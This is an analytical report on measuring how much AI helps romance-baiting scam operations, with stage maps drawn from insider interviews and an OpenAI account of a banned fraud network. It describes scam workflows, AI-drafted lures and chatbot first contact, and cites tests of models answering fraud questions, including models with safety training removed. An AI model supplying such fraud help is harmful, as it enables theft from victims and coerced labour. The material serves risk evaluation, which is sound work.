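# Estimating what AI adds to a partly automated criminal operation, stage by stage

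## What uplift means and how an industrial scam works

Uplift is how much access to an AI system changes an outcome, compared with a stated situation without it. AI companies, government institutes and academic researchers estimate uplift to judge how much a system would help someone who means to do harm. Uplift is fairly simple to estimate when one person uses AI for one task, but harder when a criminal organisation uses AI for some of its work and people for the rest, as large online fraud operations in Southeast Asia now do.

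Suppose an AI system doubles the number of people who reply to a fraudster's first message. Whether more money is stolen depends on the workers who carry on the conversations. If they have time to spare, the extra replies can lead to more victims. If they already have all the conversations they can handle, the extra replies go unanswered, and the amount stolen may not change. But if those busy workers can choose whom to pursue, a larger pool of replies lets them pick wealthier people and steal more from the same number of victims.

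### The terms

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways researchers use the word "uplift". In AI safety, it means an increase in what people can do because they have AI, with particular attention to whether the increase creates risk. In research on human performance, it means any measurable gain in performance or output, harmful or not. The paper avoids using "uplift" to label a type of study because the word doesn't specify the study's design, what it measures or even the direction of the effect. Analysts can avoid this ambiguity by always naming the outcome and the comparison, as in this example with invented figures: "AI translation raised the share of Spanish-speaking targets who replied from 2% to 4%, compared with the same workers using a dictionary."

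That result can take the form of a difference (two percentage points) or of a ratio. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses a ratio:

$$\text{efficacy uplift} = \frac{\text{expected probability of success with AI}}{\text{expected probability of success at baseline}}$$

The ratio is 2 whether the reply rate rises from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%, but the first change adds two replies per hundred messages and the second adds twenty. An analyst therefore needs the starting rate as well as the ratio to work out how much extra work arrives at the next step.

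The *baseline* is the set of people, tools and methods the operation would use without the AI system under assessment, and it is rarely empty. Scam operators look for recruits with English skills to reach Americans, according to the US Treasury Department's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. AI translation into English may add little for a team of such recruits, because its baseline is workers who already write English, but it may let a team with no English speakers target Americans.

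Which outcome to measure depends on how the harm happens. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that an experiment's notion of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model, a written account of the path from capability to harm. For fraud, that path runs through *stages*, each with its own task and result. Five stages cover most industrial fraud: lure (first contact, such as getting a stranger to answer a text message), targeting (choosing and filtering people), trust building, conversion (obtaining payment) and cash-out (moving the money).

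A stage's *pass rate* is the share of cases entering it that go on to the next stage. If 1,000 people receive a message and 30 reply, the lure has a pass rate of 3%. A stage's *capacity* is the number of cases it can handle in a given period. If ten workers can each keep up twenty conversations a week, trust building has a capacity of 200 a week. The *limiting stage* is the one whose capacity or cost currently restricts the output of the whole operation. For example, trust building is the limiting stage when its workers have no time for new replies.

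*Stage uplift* is an effect at one stage, such as the doubled replies. *Realised uplift* is the effect on the whole operation's output, such as the money stolen in a year, after accounting for the limits of every other stage. Experiments mostly measure stage uplift, but policymakers mostly want to know about realised uplift.

AI can also be used in a stage in two ways. *Assistance* means it helps a person do the task, as when a worker asks a chatbot to draft a reply, then edits and sends it. *Substitution* means it does the task in the person's place, as when software holds the conversation and no worker reads it. Assistance can let a worker handle more conversations, but the worker's hours still limit how many. Under substitution, the limit is usually the cost of running the software.

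### How a romance-baiting operation runs

Romance-baiting is a fraud in which a scammer builds an emotional relationship with the target over weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial-crime bureau, lists several names for it, including "pig butchering", which many researchers avoid because it demeans the victims. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest description of the work inside these operations, drawing on interviews with 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers who had survived trafficking.

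The scam starts with a message to a stranger, often sent as if to a wrong number, or with an approach on a dating site. In the first few conversations, the worker learns about the target's job, family and investing experience, and the team drops people who have little money or stay suspicious. The worker moves the rest to a private messaging app and writes to them regularly for weeks or months, posing as a wealthy, attractive friend or partner and gradually bringing up investing.

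Once the target trusts this persona, the worker passes the case to a senior colleague. Such a transfer between workers, teams or AI systems is a *hand-off*. The senior colleague brings the target onto an investment website that the group controls, which displays false profits. The group often allows a small withdrawal so that the scheme looks genuine. It then presses the target for larger deposits. When the target tries to take the money out, the group invents fees or technical faults, and continues until the target has nothing left or breaks off contact. According to FinCEN, scam centres then move the proceeds through professional money launderers, who set up accounts and shell companies and pass the money through networks of intermediaries.

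Much of this work happens in scam compounds, sites where organised groups house the people who carry out the fraud. C4ADS's *Deceptive by Design* (2026), an investigation by a US non-profit, found that some workers are there voluntarily and many are trafficking victims. Recruiters advertise false jobs in technology or customer service. When recruits arrive, operators take their passports and hold them through debt and violence. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Cambodian Senator Kok An and Scam Center Network Defrauding Americans* describes compounds in converted casinos and office parks, and cites trafficking victims whose managers set a daily quota of people to message and beat workers who missed it. DeSombre (2026), the US Assistant Secretary of State for East Asia and the Pacific, told the Senate in August that the number of people forced into this work in Myanmar, Cambodia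 and Laos may reach hundreds of thousands a year.

The groups divide the work because its parts require different amounts of time and skill. Trust building takes far more hours than anything else, so it makes sense to filter people before it starts. It also follows playbooks, and a coerced recruit with no experience can do it after a few weeks of standard training. Junior workers, who make up most of the staff, therefore do everything until the target trusts the persona. The last step is short but decisive, and a clumsy worker could waste weeks of preparation, so the groups keep it for their most skilled people. Gressel and colleagues conclude that these hand-offs make the operation modular, which makes new technology easier to introduce. A group can change how it finds and grooms targets without changing how it takes their money. The hand-offs are also natural places for an analyst to divide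 the operation into stages, since a case visibly passes from one worker to another there.

DeSombre put reported American losses to scam groups based in Southeast Asia at $12.5 billion in 2025. He called this an initial and conservative estimate, and Bedard (2026), a second State Department official who gave evidence for the same hearing, expected it to rise considerably. The figure includes the groups' other scams along with romance-baiting, leaves out victims in other countries, and does not separate losses that involved AI from those that did not.

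Two similar figures measure something else. C4ADS quotes $12.5 billion for all reported fraud losses in the United States in 2024, whoever committed the fraud. FinCEN's $12.7 billion is the value of suspicious activity that financial firms linked to digital-asset investment scams in reports filed between September 2023 and December 2025, not the amount victims lost.

### Three published ways of dividing a scam

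Gressel and colleagues divide romance-baiting into Hook (first contact), Line (building trust) and Sinker (taking money). OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025), an account of fraud networks the company had banned from ChatGPT, divides scams in general into the ping (cold outreach), the zing (stirring up enthusiasm or panic) and the sting (extracting money or valuable information). In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, derive six stages from British fraud law and reported incidents. The table compares the three schemes with the five stages defined above.

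| Stage | Gressel and colleagues | OpenAI | Mai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lure | Hook | Ping | Engagement and execution (first contact) |
| Targeting | Hook, continuing into early Line | No separate stage | Intelligence gathering and reconnaissance |
| Trust building | Line | Zing | Engagement and execution (building rapport) |
| Conversion | Sinker | Sting | Engagement and execution (getting the target to hand over assets or information) |
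| Cash-out | End of Sinker | Not covered | Not covered |
| Work that serves several stages | Not separated | Not separated | Planning and preparation; falsification (fake identities, websites and documents); evasion of detection; scaling to more targets |

The schemes differ because they serve different purposes. Hook, Line and Sinker divides the scam by which staff do the work, with the third stage starting when junior workers hand over to senior ones. OpenAI's three words describe what happens to the target, and they fit a scam that frightens someone into paying within the hour as well as one that takes months. Zing therefore matches trust building only loosely. Mai and colleagues needed a list of tasks a criminal might bring to a chatbot because they were writing test questions for each one.

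This affects how well a finding from one scheme applies to another. "Engagement and execution" covers first contact, rapport and the final deception, so an analyst cannot tell from a test score for that stage which of the three improved. Scaling is a rise in capacity, in the sense used above, rather than a step that a target passes through, so an analyst who gave it its own pass rate would count the same effect twice.

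The five-stage division separates lure and targeting, which are combined in Hook and Sinker. They need separate estimates because AI that writes better opening messages may bring in more replies without making it easier to tell which of the people replying have money. Cash-out also needs its own estimate because outside launderers often do that work, and a group that suddenly steals twice as much may not find anyone to launder the money.

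### Why a general capability score does not answer the question

Uplift is a comparison between how people perform with a model and how they perform without it. The scores developers publish for each new model on tests of reasoning, coding and knowledge describe the model working alone, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more help to criminals. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers report results for people alone, for AI alone and for the two together, along with the uplift ratio and its margin of error. If people alone already do well, even an excellent model can add little. In the biology experiment mentioned earlier, for example, volunteers without an AI system completed a laboratory protocol mostly successfully.

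The same AI can also add different amounts to different crimes, so uplift depends on both the system and the operation. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, AI at the level of the best systems of the time raised the estimated chance of success for all but two types of attack, a data breach and an espionage operation. These estimates come from a model, not from observed attacks.

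Mai and colleagues tested the link with fraud more directly. They put sequences of questions about romance scams, impersonation of company executives and identity theft to fourteen language models available in 2025, and graded how usable the answers were on a six-point scale. Larger or newer models did not score consistently higher. When the questions sounded harmless, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then among the strongest models, had the lowest predicted score, 1.45. The highest, 3.26, went to a small model with its safety training removed. Ability still mattered somewhat, since among models that reason at length before answering, longer reasoning was associated with more help. But the grades combine a model's ability with its readiness to comply, and capability scores don't measure whether a criminal group has access to a compliant model. The study also relied on experts' judgement of what a person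 could find with an ordinary web search instead of measuring it, so its grades do not yet measure uplift.

Uplift also depends on which tasks fraud groups give to AI. OpenAI found that the networks it banned mostly added AI to scams they already ran, mainly for translation and writing messages. A model that is much better at mathematics may be hardly any better at these tasks.

Price can matter more than any of these. Mai and colleagues cite earlier work by Kamilė Lukošiūtė and Adam Swanda, which suggests that capability tests mismeasure risk when they leave out cost, barriers to entry and scale. The insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed up to 2025 said the main obstacle to full automation was that trafficked workers still cost less than access to a model. For a group in that position, a much cheaper model with the same capability could increase the amount stolen by more than a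 more capable model at the old price.

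## Choosing the actor, the comparison and the outcome

An analyst estimating how much AI helps a criminal operation first has to decide whom it helps, what they would use without it, and which result to measure. Depending on those choices, the same evidence can show a large effect or none. For example, a cheaper model matters much more to a group that houses and guards hundreds of workers, some of whom software could replace, than to someone running a scam alone.

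### The actor

Mai and colleagues wrote three versions of each fraud scenario, one for an individual with few technical skills, one for an individual who can program or knows cybersecurity, and one for an organised group with specialised roles. Similar types of actor appear in romance-baiting, and each probably gains from AI at a different stage because each lacks something different.

A lone beginner may not know how to start a conversation with a stranger or keep a false identity consistent for weeks, so AI could greatly improve their lure and trust building. But they still need a way to launder the money, which a chatbot can't supply, so a large stage uplift may produce little realised uplift.

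A skilled individual can already write well and deceive people but has limited time. For this person, AI mainly adds capacity in trust building, because it can keep more conversations going at once.

An established organisation has staff, launderers and tested scripts. One trafficking survivor told Gressel and colleagues that workers copied and pasted prepared dialogue, so for that group AI-written messages would replace something that already worked. Such an organisation gains more from reaching people in new languages, which affects lure and targeting, and from needing fewer workers for trust building.

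These are expectations to test. In cybercrime, the models in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* did not consistently show AI helping low-skilled attackers more than high-skilled ones, or the reverse. A result for one kind of actor also does not automatically apply to another. For example, a trial on students who have never run a scam is mainly evidence about beginners. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that every trial state which people, tasks and settings its findings cover, including whether participants are novices or experts and whether they are used to working with AI.

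The analyst must also choose whether to estimate AI's effect on one group or on all groups. AI could increase total harm by letting new groups start, even if every existing group's takings stayed the same.

### The comparison

Much of the current thinking about baselines for AI misuse goes back to *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024). The paper covers open models, whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) anyone can download. It defines *marginal risk* as the extra risk of misuse that these models create beyond closed models or older technology such as web search. For example, an open model can give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but so can the internet. Researchers who leave out that comparison can reach opposite conclusions from the same model output.

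The framework has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, describes the existing risk, describes the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could respond, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The step on defences is easy to neglect. Email filters can catch a fraudulent message whether a person or a model wrote it, so better writing may add less harm than a test of the writing alone suggests.

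Kapoor and colleagues applied the framework to seven earlier studies of misuse, including one on targeted phishing and one on voice-cloning scams, and judged the analysis incomplete in six. They said those six were insufficient on their own to show that open models had increased the risk, but did not call them wrong. They also said that the framework can't be used to determine whether to release a model, since it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or cover dangers nobody has thought of.

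For fraud, an analyst could reasonably choose any of five baselines.

| Comparison | Question it suits | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| No AI at all | How much has AI changed fraud since groups began using it? | Few groups may still work this way |
| Web search | Does a chatbot provide information that a criminal could not easily find? | Search engines now include AI, and a search engine cannot talk to a target |
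| Ordinary translation software and paper scripts | How much do language models add to the tools groups had before? | Older tools varied from group to group |
| Last year's models | How much does a new model add to the previous ones? | Small yearly increases can hide a large total |
| Freely downloadable models | How much would restricting a closed model achieve? | The best downloadable model keeps changing, and a group may not use it |

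The "no AI" comparison needs a definition, because ordinary translation software is a form of AI. An analyst who means "no language models" should say so.

A baseline without AI suits historical questions, such as how much AI has added to fraud losses since 2022. Comparing this year's models with last year's would miss most of that increase. A company deciding whether to release a model needs a different baseline, the next-best tool criminals could use, because they will have that tool whatever the company decides. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore treats the added risk as minimal when an open model only replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible, and notes that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from an industry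 body founded by AI companies, likewise looks for models that are more than a "similarly effective alternative to existing tools".

Suppose 2% of targets reply when workers use paper scripts, 3.8% when workers use last year's model, and 4% when workers use a new one. The new model doubles the reply rate compared with scripts but raises it by only about 5% compared with last year's model. Both results are correct, but the second is the one relevant to deciding whether to release the new model.

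The next-best tool is the one a group would turn to, which may not be the best one available. Mai and colleagues found that models with their safety training removed gave ready-to-use material, or something more advanced, in 22.5% of answers, against 5.6% across all the models they tested. A comparison that includes only well-guarded commercial models could therefore underestimate what criminals already have. But insiders told Gressel and colleagues that they had strict instructions to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. A group can run a downloaded model on its own computers without sending data to the developer, but it may still avoid the model if it distrusts the developer.

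### Why a baseline without AI is now hard to observe

Gressel and colleagues began asking about AI in their interviews in late 2024, and all 34 insiders they interviewed from then on described using it in their daily work. So an analyst looking for a similar operation without AI may not find one.

Experiments have a related problem. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, warns that people in a comparison group may encounter AI through an ordinary search engine or use a chatbot after hours. This usually makes AI's effect look smaller than it is. In the example above, the new model raises the reply rate from 2% with scripts to 4%. If a quarter of the workers in the scripts-only group secretly used the model, that group's average would be 2.5%, and the experiment would show a gain of 1.5 percentage points instead of 2.

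Older data avoids this problem, but a simple before-and-after comparison would count other changes since then as effects of AI. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* bases its no-AI baseline mostly on statistics that go back two or three years, before attackers widely adopted AI. Defences, policing and criminal methods have also changed since then, and the paper notes that ransom payments can swing widely from one year to the next.

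### Objections to comparing with other models

Release decisions need an up-to-date baseline, but a baseline that moves with every release can hide growing harm. If five models in succession each increase fraud losses by 10% over the one before, losses end up 61% higher (1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61), although no single release looked alarming. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* raises this concern after a review of developers' safety policies, which were inconsistent in their choice of baseline. It recommends that developers state whether they compare a model with a world before modern AI or with the riskiest models already available.

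*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that the safety frameworks of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. A company might weaken its safeguards because a competitor had released a similar model with weaker ones. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that this would add little to the total risk. Williams and colleagues think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure but doubt this use of it. A company can't easily verify a competitor's capabilities or safeguards, some risks grow with the number of users, and criminals may be able to do more with two models together than with either alone. A second model could also help a fraud group whose account the first provider had closed, even if the two models were equally capable.

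Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point to a precedent in European transport regulation, which requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as the existing state of the art. They contrast the stable baselines of mature safety-critical industries with those of AI developers, which differ between companies and shift over time. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that open releases can raise the baseline permanently, because a company can withdraw a closed model but not weights that people have already downloaded.

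The next-best tool is still a reasonable baseline for a release decision, but these objections are a reason to report a second result, measured from a fixed date, so that the total remains visible. Both results should be in absolute amounts, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends. A 5% rise in the $12.5 billion that Americans reportedly lost to Southeast Asian scam groups in 2025 would be $625 million, whereas a 50% rise in a fraud that takes $10 million a year would be only $5 million.

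### The outcome

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying how often a harmful chain of events begins, how likely it is to run to the end, and how much harm results. They measured harm from cybercrime in US dollars, which makes totals easy to compare but leaves out psychological and physical harm.

Fraud has at least five outcomes that a study could measure. Attempts are the simplest for the group to count, but most of them cost the target nothing. The number of victims can stay the same while a group moves on to richer people. The amount of money lost would reflect that change, although the same sum may be a nuisance to one person and another's life savings. Criminal profit is what the group keeps after paying for workers, premises and launderers, and it helps predict whether the group will expand. The fifth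 outcome is the violence and debt that coerced workers suffer, which none of the other four measures.

The choice matters most when AI reduces a group's costs without increasing what it steals. In an invented example, a group has 80 workers building trust with targets and a few senior staff who persuade the targets to invest. The senior staff can handle only 20 cases a month, and the workers already supply that many. Each case brings in $30,000 on average, so victims lose $600,000 a month. Each worker costs the group $800 a month. With AI drafting replies, 40 workers can do the same work.

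| Monthly result | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the senior staff handle | 20 | 20 |
| Money victims lose | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Cost of trust-building workers | $64,000 | $32,000 |
| Cost of AI | $0 | $6,000 |
| Change in profit | – | +$26,000 |

The uplift is zero if the outcome is money lost, and $26,000 a month if it is profit. The workers could end up better or worse off. The group might hold fewer people captive, or it might move the other 40 to a different scam and raise the quotas of those who remain. The period also matters, because the group could spend its extra profit on more senior staff and steal more the following year.

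The arrangement is realistic because senior staff still control the final stage. Gressel and colleagues expect groups to use automation to both cut labour costs and reach more people. How groups divide the gain between the two is unknown.

### Efficacy, volume and target uplift

AI can increase harm by making each attempt more likely to succeed, by increasing the number of attempts, or by bringing more valuable victims within reach. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which comes from the research organisation SaferAI, calls these efficacy, volume and target uplift. Efficacy uplift is the ratio given earlier, the expected probability of success with AI divided by the probability at baseline. Volume uplift compares the total number of attempts in the same way:

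$$\text{volume uplift} = \frac{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{AI}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{AI}}}{N_{\text{attempts}}^{\text{baseline}} \times N_{\text{actors}}^{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here *N*<sub>attempts</sub> is the number of attempts each actor makes in a year, and *N*<sub>actors</sub> is the number of actors.

Suppose 50 groups each contact 10,000 people a year, and one contact in a thousand leads to a payment. That makes 500,000 attempts and 500 victims. With AI, 60 groups each contact 15,000 people, and 1.2 in a thousand pay. Attempts rise to 900,000, so the volume uplift is 1.8 and the efficacy uplift is 1.2. Their product is 2.16, which matches the rise from 500 victims to 1,080. Losses would rise by the same factor only if the average loss per victim stayed the same.

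One ratio can also rise while the other falls. If a group sends twice as many messages but has no time to answer the extra replies, it gets the same number of victims from twice as many attempts, so its volume uplift is 2 and its efficacy uplift is 0.5. Reporting either ratio alone would mislead. The analyst also has to define an attempt, because both ratios would differ depending on whether first messages or conversations are counted.

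Target uplift is how much AI helps a criminal go after larger, richer or better-defended victims. SaferAI found no simple equation for it. Each of its models fixes the type of target in advance, so a shift from one type to another shows up only when models are compared. The researchers therefore checked whether the numbers of attackers and successful attacks grew faster for large targets than for small ones, and found no clear pattern. A single ratio would also have to weigh a victim's wealth against how hard that person is to deceive. For fraud, an analyst can instead report who the victims are with and without AI, for example by language, savings and average loss.

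### A question specific enough to answer

For a worked example, an established organisation is the natural actor, because the best evidence about romance-baiting comes from inside such groups. Gressel and colleagues mapped one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, which gives a realistic size. Translation software and scripts make a suitable baseline for asking what language models add as a whole, though a company deciding whether to release one particular model would replace them with the next-best model. Money lost is the main outcome, and holding the staff constant separates the effect of AI from the effect of hiring. With those choices made, the question is:

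> An established romance-baiting organisation has 300 staff. Its workers could write and translate messages during lure, targeting and trust building with the language models available in December 2026, or with only ordinary translation software and written scripts. If the number of staff, the senior workers who handle conversion and the cash-out arrangements stayed the same, how much more would victims lose to the organisation over twelve months, in US dollars, if its workers used the language models?

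## Mapping the stages from scam-compound evidence

An analyst needs a stage map to answer a question like the one about the 300-person organisation. The map is a table with a row for each stage, recording who does the work, its inputs and outputs, and AI's role. The fields below make up a blank map.

| Field | What to record for each stage | Mistake to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Who does it | The worker, team, outside contractor or AI system | Assuming that each job title is a different person |
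| What enters and leaves | The cases that arrive and the cases that go on | Counting messages in one row and people in the next |
| Pass rate | The share of cases that go on | Using a rate from a different kind of scam |
| Capacity | The cases the stage can finish in a month | Counting open conversations as finished ones |
| Cost | Wages, software and fees | Leaving out housing, guards and bribes |
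| Hand-off | Who receives the case, and what prompts the transfer | Missing a transfer because the persona's name stays the same |
| AI's role | None, assistance or substitution, and for which task | Writing only "uses AI" |

Each entry also needs a source and a date, because operations change quickly and a figure from 2022 may not hold in 2026.

Capacity takes a small calculation for trust building, because a worker keeps many conversations going at once and each lasts for days or weeks:

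$$\text{cases finished per worker per month} = \frac{\text{conversations open at once} \times 30}{\text{days each conversation lasts}}$$

Accounts of how long these conversations last differ widely. Hansen (2026), in *Inside the economics of Southeast Asia's scam centers*, interviewed Akshit, who was sold to a compound in Sihanoukville, Cambodia. A worker there texted a target for three or four days before passing the case on. The insiders who spoke to Gressel and colleagues described weeks or months. A worker who can keep 20 conversations open (an invented figure) could handle 150 cases a month if each conversation lasts four days, but about 14 if each lasts six weeks. An analyst who took the number of workers from one compound and the length of conversations from another could misestimate capacity by a factor of ten.

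### When to split or merge stages

The five stages are a starting point. A stage is worth splitting if the case moves to a different worker, team or system partway through, if AI's role changes, or if the two halves are limited by different resources, such as staff hours in one and advertising money in the other.

Merging two stages makes sense when one worker does both in the same conversation and nobody counts the people who pass from one to the next. The merged pass rate is the product of the two rates. If 3% of people reply and the team keeps 40% of those, 1.2% get through. But if AI then raises the 1.2% to 2%, the analyst can't tell whether the messages improved or the team became less choosy, and a less choosy team would probably lose more people at later stages.

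*Real-time Chatbot Romance Scam Detection in Stage Classification* (2026) summarises an older four-stage model, by Andoh-Baidoo, in which scammers recruit people, train them, make small demands for money and then make large ones. Recruitment and training, like scaling, don't belong in the sequence because no target passes through them, but they matter because they determine how many workers the other stages have. The split between small and large demands is worth borrowing, since some victims will pay the small ones and refuse the large ones.

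A department's name may not match the stage it handles. *The Milking*, an investigation by the Swedish non-profit Qurium, covers a different kind of investment fraud, run from call centres. The "conversion department" there enrols people on the fake platform and patiently helps them with passwords and documents. An analyst who matched departments to stages by name would count those people as having paid, when some may only have signed up.

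Different roles aren't always filled by different people, either. Akshit told Hansen about a "developer" who made first contact, a "chatter" who kept the conversation going and a "killer" who talked the target through the transfer. Akshit worked in all three roles. In the groups that Gressel and colleagues studied, junior workers never did the last step. If AI cut the hours needed for first contact, Akshit's team could spend those hours on transfers. A group that reserves transfers for senior staff could not, and its extra cases would have to wait for those staff.

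### What insiders reported

Between 2022 and 2025, Gressel and colleagues interviewed 115 low-level workers and 30 people in other positions, including team leaders, compound managers, smugglers, money launderers and AI specialists. They also interviewed five victims from a Chinese support group. To protect the interviewees, they took notes instead of recording. Two of the researchers sorted the same set of interviews by theme and largely agreed, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.82 (0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 1 is perfect agreement).

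The researchers' most useful figures for a stage map come from the division of about 300 people in Myanmar. They worked out its structure from floor plans that trafficking victims drew and staffing data that human-resources staff confirmed. About 260 people (87%) did first contact and trust building, and the other 40 (13%) did everything else.

"Everything else" includes taking money from victims, managing the division, laundering the proceeds and running the technology. So at most 40 people handle conversion, and the real number could be much lower. Another insider described a company with teams of 12. At that size, 260 workers would need about 22 leaders, more than half of the 40 if the researchers counted leaders among them. But some leaders may handle conversion themselves. One worker said a manager took over the account once the victim agreed to invest.

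The 87% figure is hard to use because it combines lure, targeting and trust building, so it can't show how many of the 260 people do each. It is also a share of staff, which may differ from the share of costs. And it describes one division, though the researchers apply it to scam labour in general in their summary.

The evidence on hand-offs is broader. The researchers recorded systematic hand-offs in 127 of the 145 insider accounts, and they write that all 145 insiders stressed the role of senior specialists in carrying out the final stage. Akshit's compound was arranged differently, so an analyst should check each group's arrangement.

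All 34 insiders who described their daily use of AI named ChatGPT. Gressel and colleagues called a use routine if at least 75% of the 34 described it (26 people or more) and emerging if fewer than 35% did (11 or fewer). The stages and roles in this table are an interpretation of their descriptions.

| Use of AI | How common | Main stage | AI's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating messages, improving their tone and drafting replies | Routine | Trust building, also lure and targeting | Assistance |
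| Changing a worker's face in short video calls | Routine | Trust building | Assistance |
| Writing varied opening messages | Emerging | Lure | Assistance, or substitution if software also sends them |
| Sharing instructions that have worked well with the model | Emerging | Any stage with written messages | Assistance |
| Generating replies to several targets at once for one worker | Emerging | Trust building | Assistance, close to substitution |

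One insider described bots that sent greetings until a target replied and a person took over. No interviewee reported software that handled all of trust building. The use of AI in the last row of the table matters most for capacity, because it would let each worker keep more conversations open. These percentages count interviewees, some of whom may have worked at the same site, so they don't measure the share of groups that use AI in each way or the share of messages it writes.

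The researchers found interviewees through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and included only people who were physically safe and mentally stable enough to take part. People still inside the compounds, and people who went willingly and stayed, are probably underrepresented. Akshit guessed that 40% of the workers in his compound were willing, a figure Hansen thinks may be too high. If willing workers are better at the job or do different tasks, a map based on survivors' accounts will get both pass rates and capacity wrong.

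Junior workers also can't see what happens after they hand a case over. One told Gressel and colleagues, "I do not know how they cheat the money". Another team took over the account once the relationship was stable. The interviews therefore cover the early stages in the most detail, and they include no pass rates for any stage. The study's seven-day conversation experiment compared AI with people at building trust, but it used volunteers, not a scam group's real targets.

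Akshit's account gives a rough idea of output per worker. Everyone in his team had a target of $10,000 a month, and a victim usually lost a few thousand dollars in total. At $3,000 each, a worker would need three or four victims a month. Akshit showed Hansen payroll sheets with many payouts in the low hundreds of dollars. Hansen takes this to mean that those workers brought in only a few thousand dollars a month, perhaps from one victim. Gressel and colleagues write that losses frequently reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars. The two accounts may describe different scams, and people may also remember the largest losses best. Until better data exists, a map should show both figures as a range.

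### The "Date Bait" case as a completed map

An AI company can see some of what interviews miss, because scam workers paste their messages and internal records into its models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a network the company banned and named "Date Bait". The network very likely operated from Cambodia, and it targeted young men in Indonesia with a fake dating service. It combined a romance scam with a task scam, in which the target keeps paying to complete tasks in the hope of a reward that doesn't exist.

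The workers used ChatGPT to write advertisements and paid to run them on social media. Each advertisement linked to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist, which asked each man what kind of relationship he wanted and sent him to a private messaging app. There, human operators posed as receptionists, using ChatGPT and some automated replies, and invited him to join a fake dating platform. Once he trusted the receptionist, a "mentor" took over. The mentors used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to pay for a series of increasingly expensive tasks. Finally, the workers invented fees to obtain one larger payment, then blocked him.

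| Stage | Who or what does it | What enters → what leaves | Hand-off | AI's role | Pass rate, capacity and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting | Staff who choose the advertising audience | Social media users → the chosen audience | To the advertising platform | None reported | Unknown |
| Lure: advertisement | Staff, with the platform delivering it | People who see it → people who click | To the chatbot | Assistance | Unknown |
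| Lure: first conversation | Chatbot | People who click → people who move to the messaging app | To a receptionist persona | Substitution | Pass rate and cost unknown; capacity depends little on staff hours |
| Trust building | Human operators and automated replies | New contacts → people who trust the receptionist | To a mentor | Assistance and substitution | Perhaps hundreds of targets at a time across the operation |
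| Conversion: paid tasks | Mentors | People who trust the receptionist → people who have paid | Unclear | Assistance | Unknown |
| Conversion: final demand | Workers, possibly the same mentors | People who have paid → closed cases | Unclear | Assistance | Perhaps thousands of dollars a day from the whole operation |
| Cash-out | Unknown | Bank and digital-wallet payments → unknown | Unknown | None reported | Unknown |

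The lure takes two rows because AI's role changes after the target clicks the advertisement. A person used AI to write the advertisement, but software held the first conversation alone, so the operation could have handled more clicks at that point without more staff. Targeting comes first here because the workers chose an audience before contacting anyone. In the wrong-number scams described earlier, most filtering happens after the target replies.

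In the five-stage scheme, conversion begins with the first paid task. This is earlier than in OpenAI's account, which counts the paid tasks as part of the "zing" and keeps the "sting" for the final demand. An analyst who treated the "zing" as trust building would miss the hand-off from receptionist to mentor and attribute any help AI gave the mentors to the wrong stage.

The numbers are the weakest part of the map. OpenAI says the network was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The workers' messages suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. If "hundreds" means 200 to 900 victims a month and "thousands" means $2,000 to $9,000 a day, the average victim lost between about $70 and $1,350, a twentyfold range. Workers may also exaggerate in reports to managers who punish missed quotas.

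Even the published currency conversions need checking. OpenAI shows a letter that demanded 20,500,000 rupiah from one victim and converts this to $12,000, but at roughly 17,000 rupiah to the dollar, it is about $1,200.

A provider also sees only how its own models are used. "None reported" in the table means OpenAI did not report its models doing that work, but the group may have used another company's. OpenAI notes that the people it bans may use different models at different points in their work. OpenAI also considers the targeted advertisements a key reason that people responded, so a stage with a blank in the AI column can still be important.

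OpenAI calls the combination of manual use and an automated chatbot unusual. A second Cambodian network in the same publication, which posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to earlier scams, mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages to and from targets, which is assistance rather than substitution. "Date Bait" shows that substitution at first contact is possible for a working scam group, but not how common it is.

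### Recording the support work

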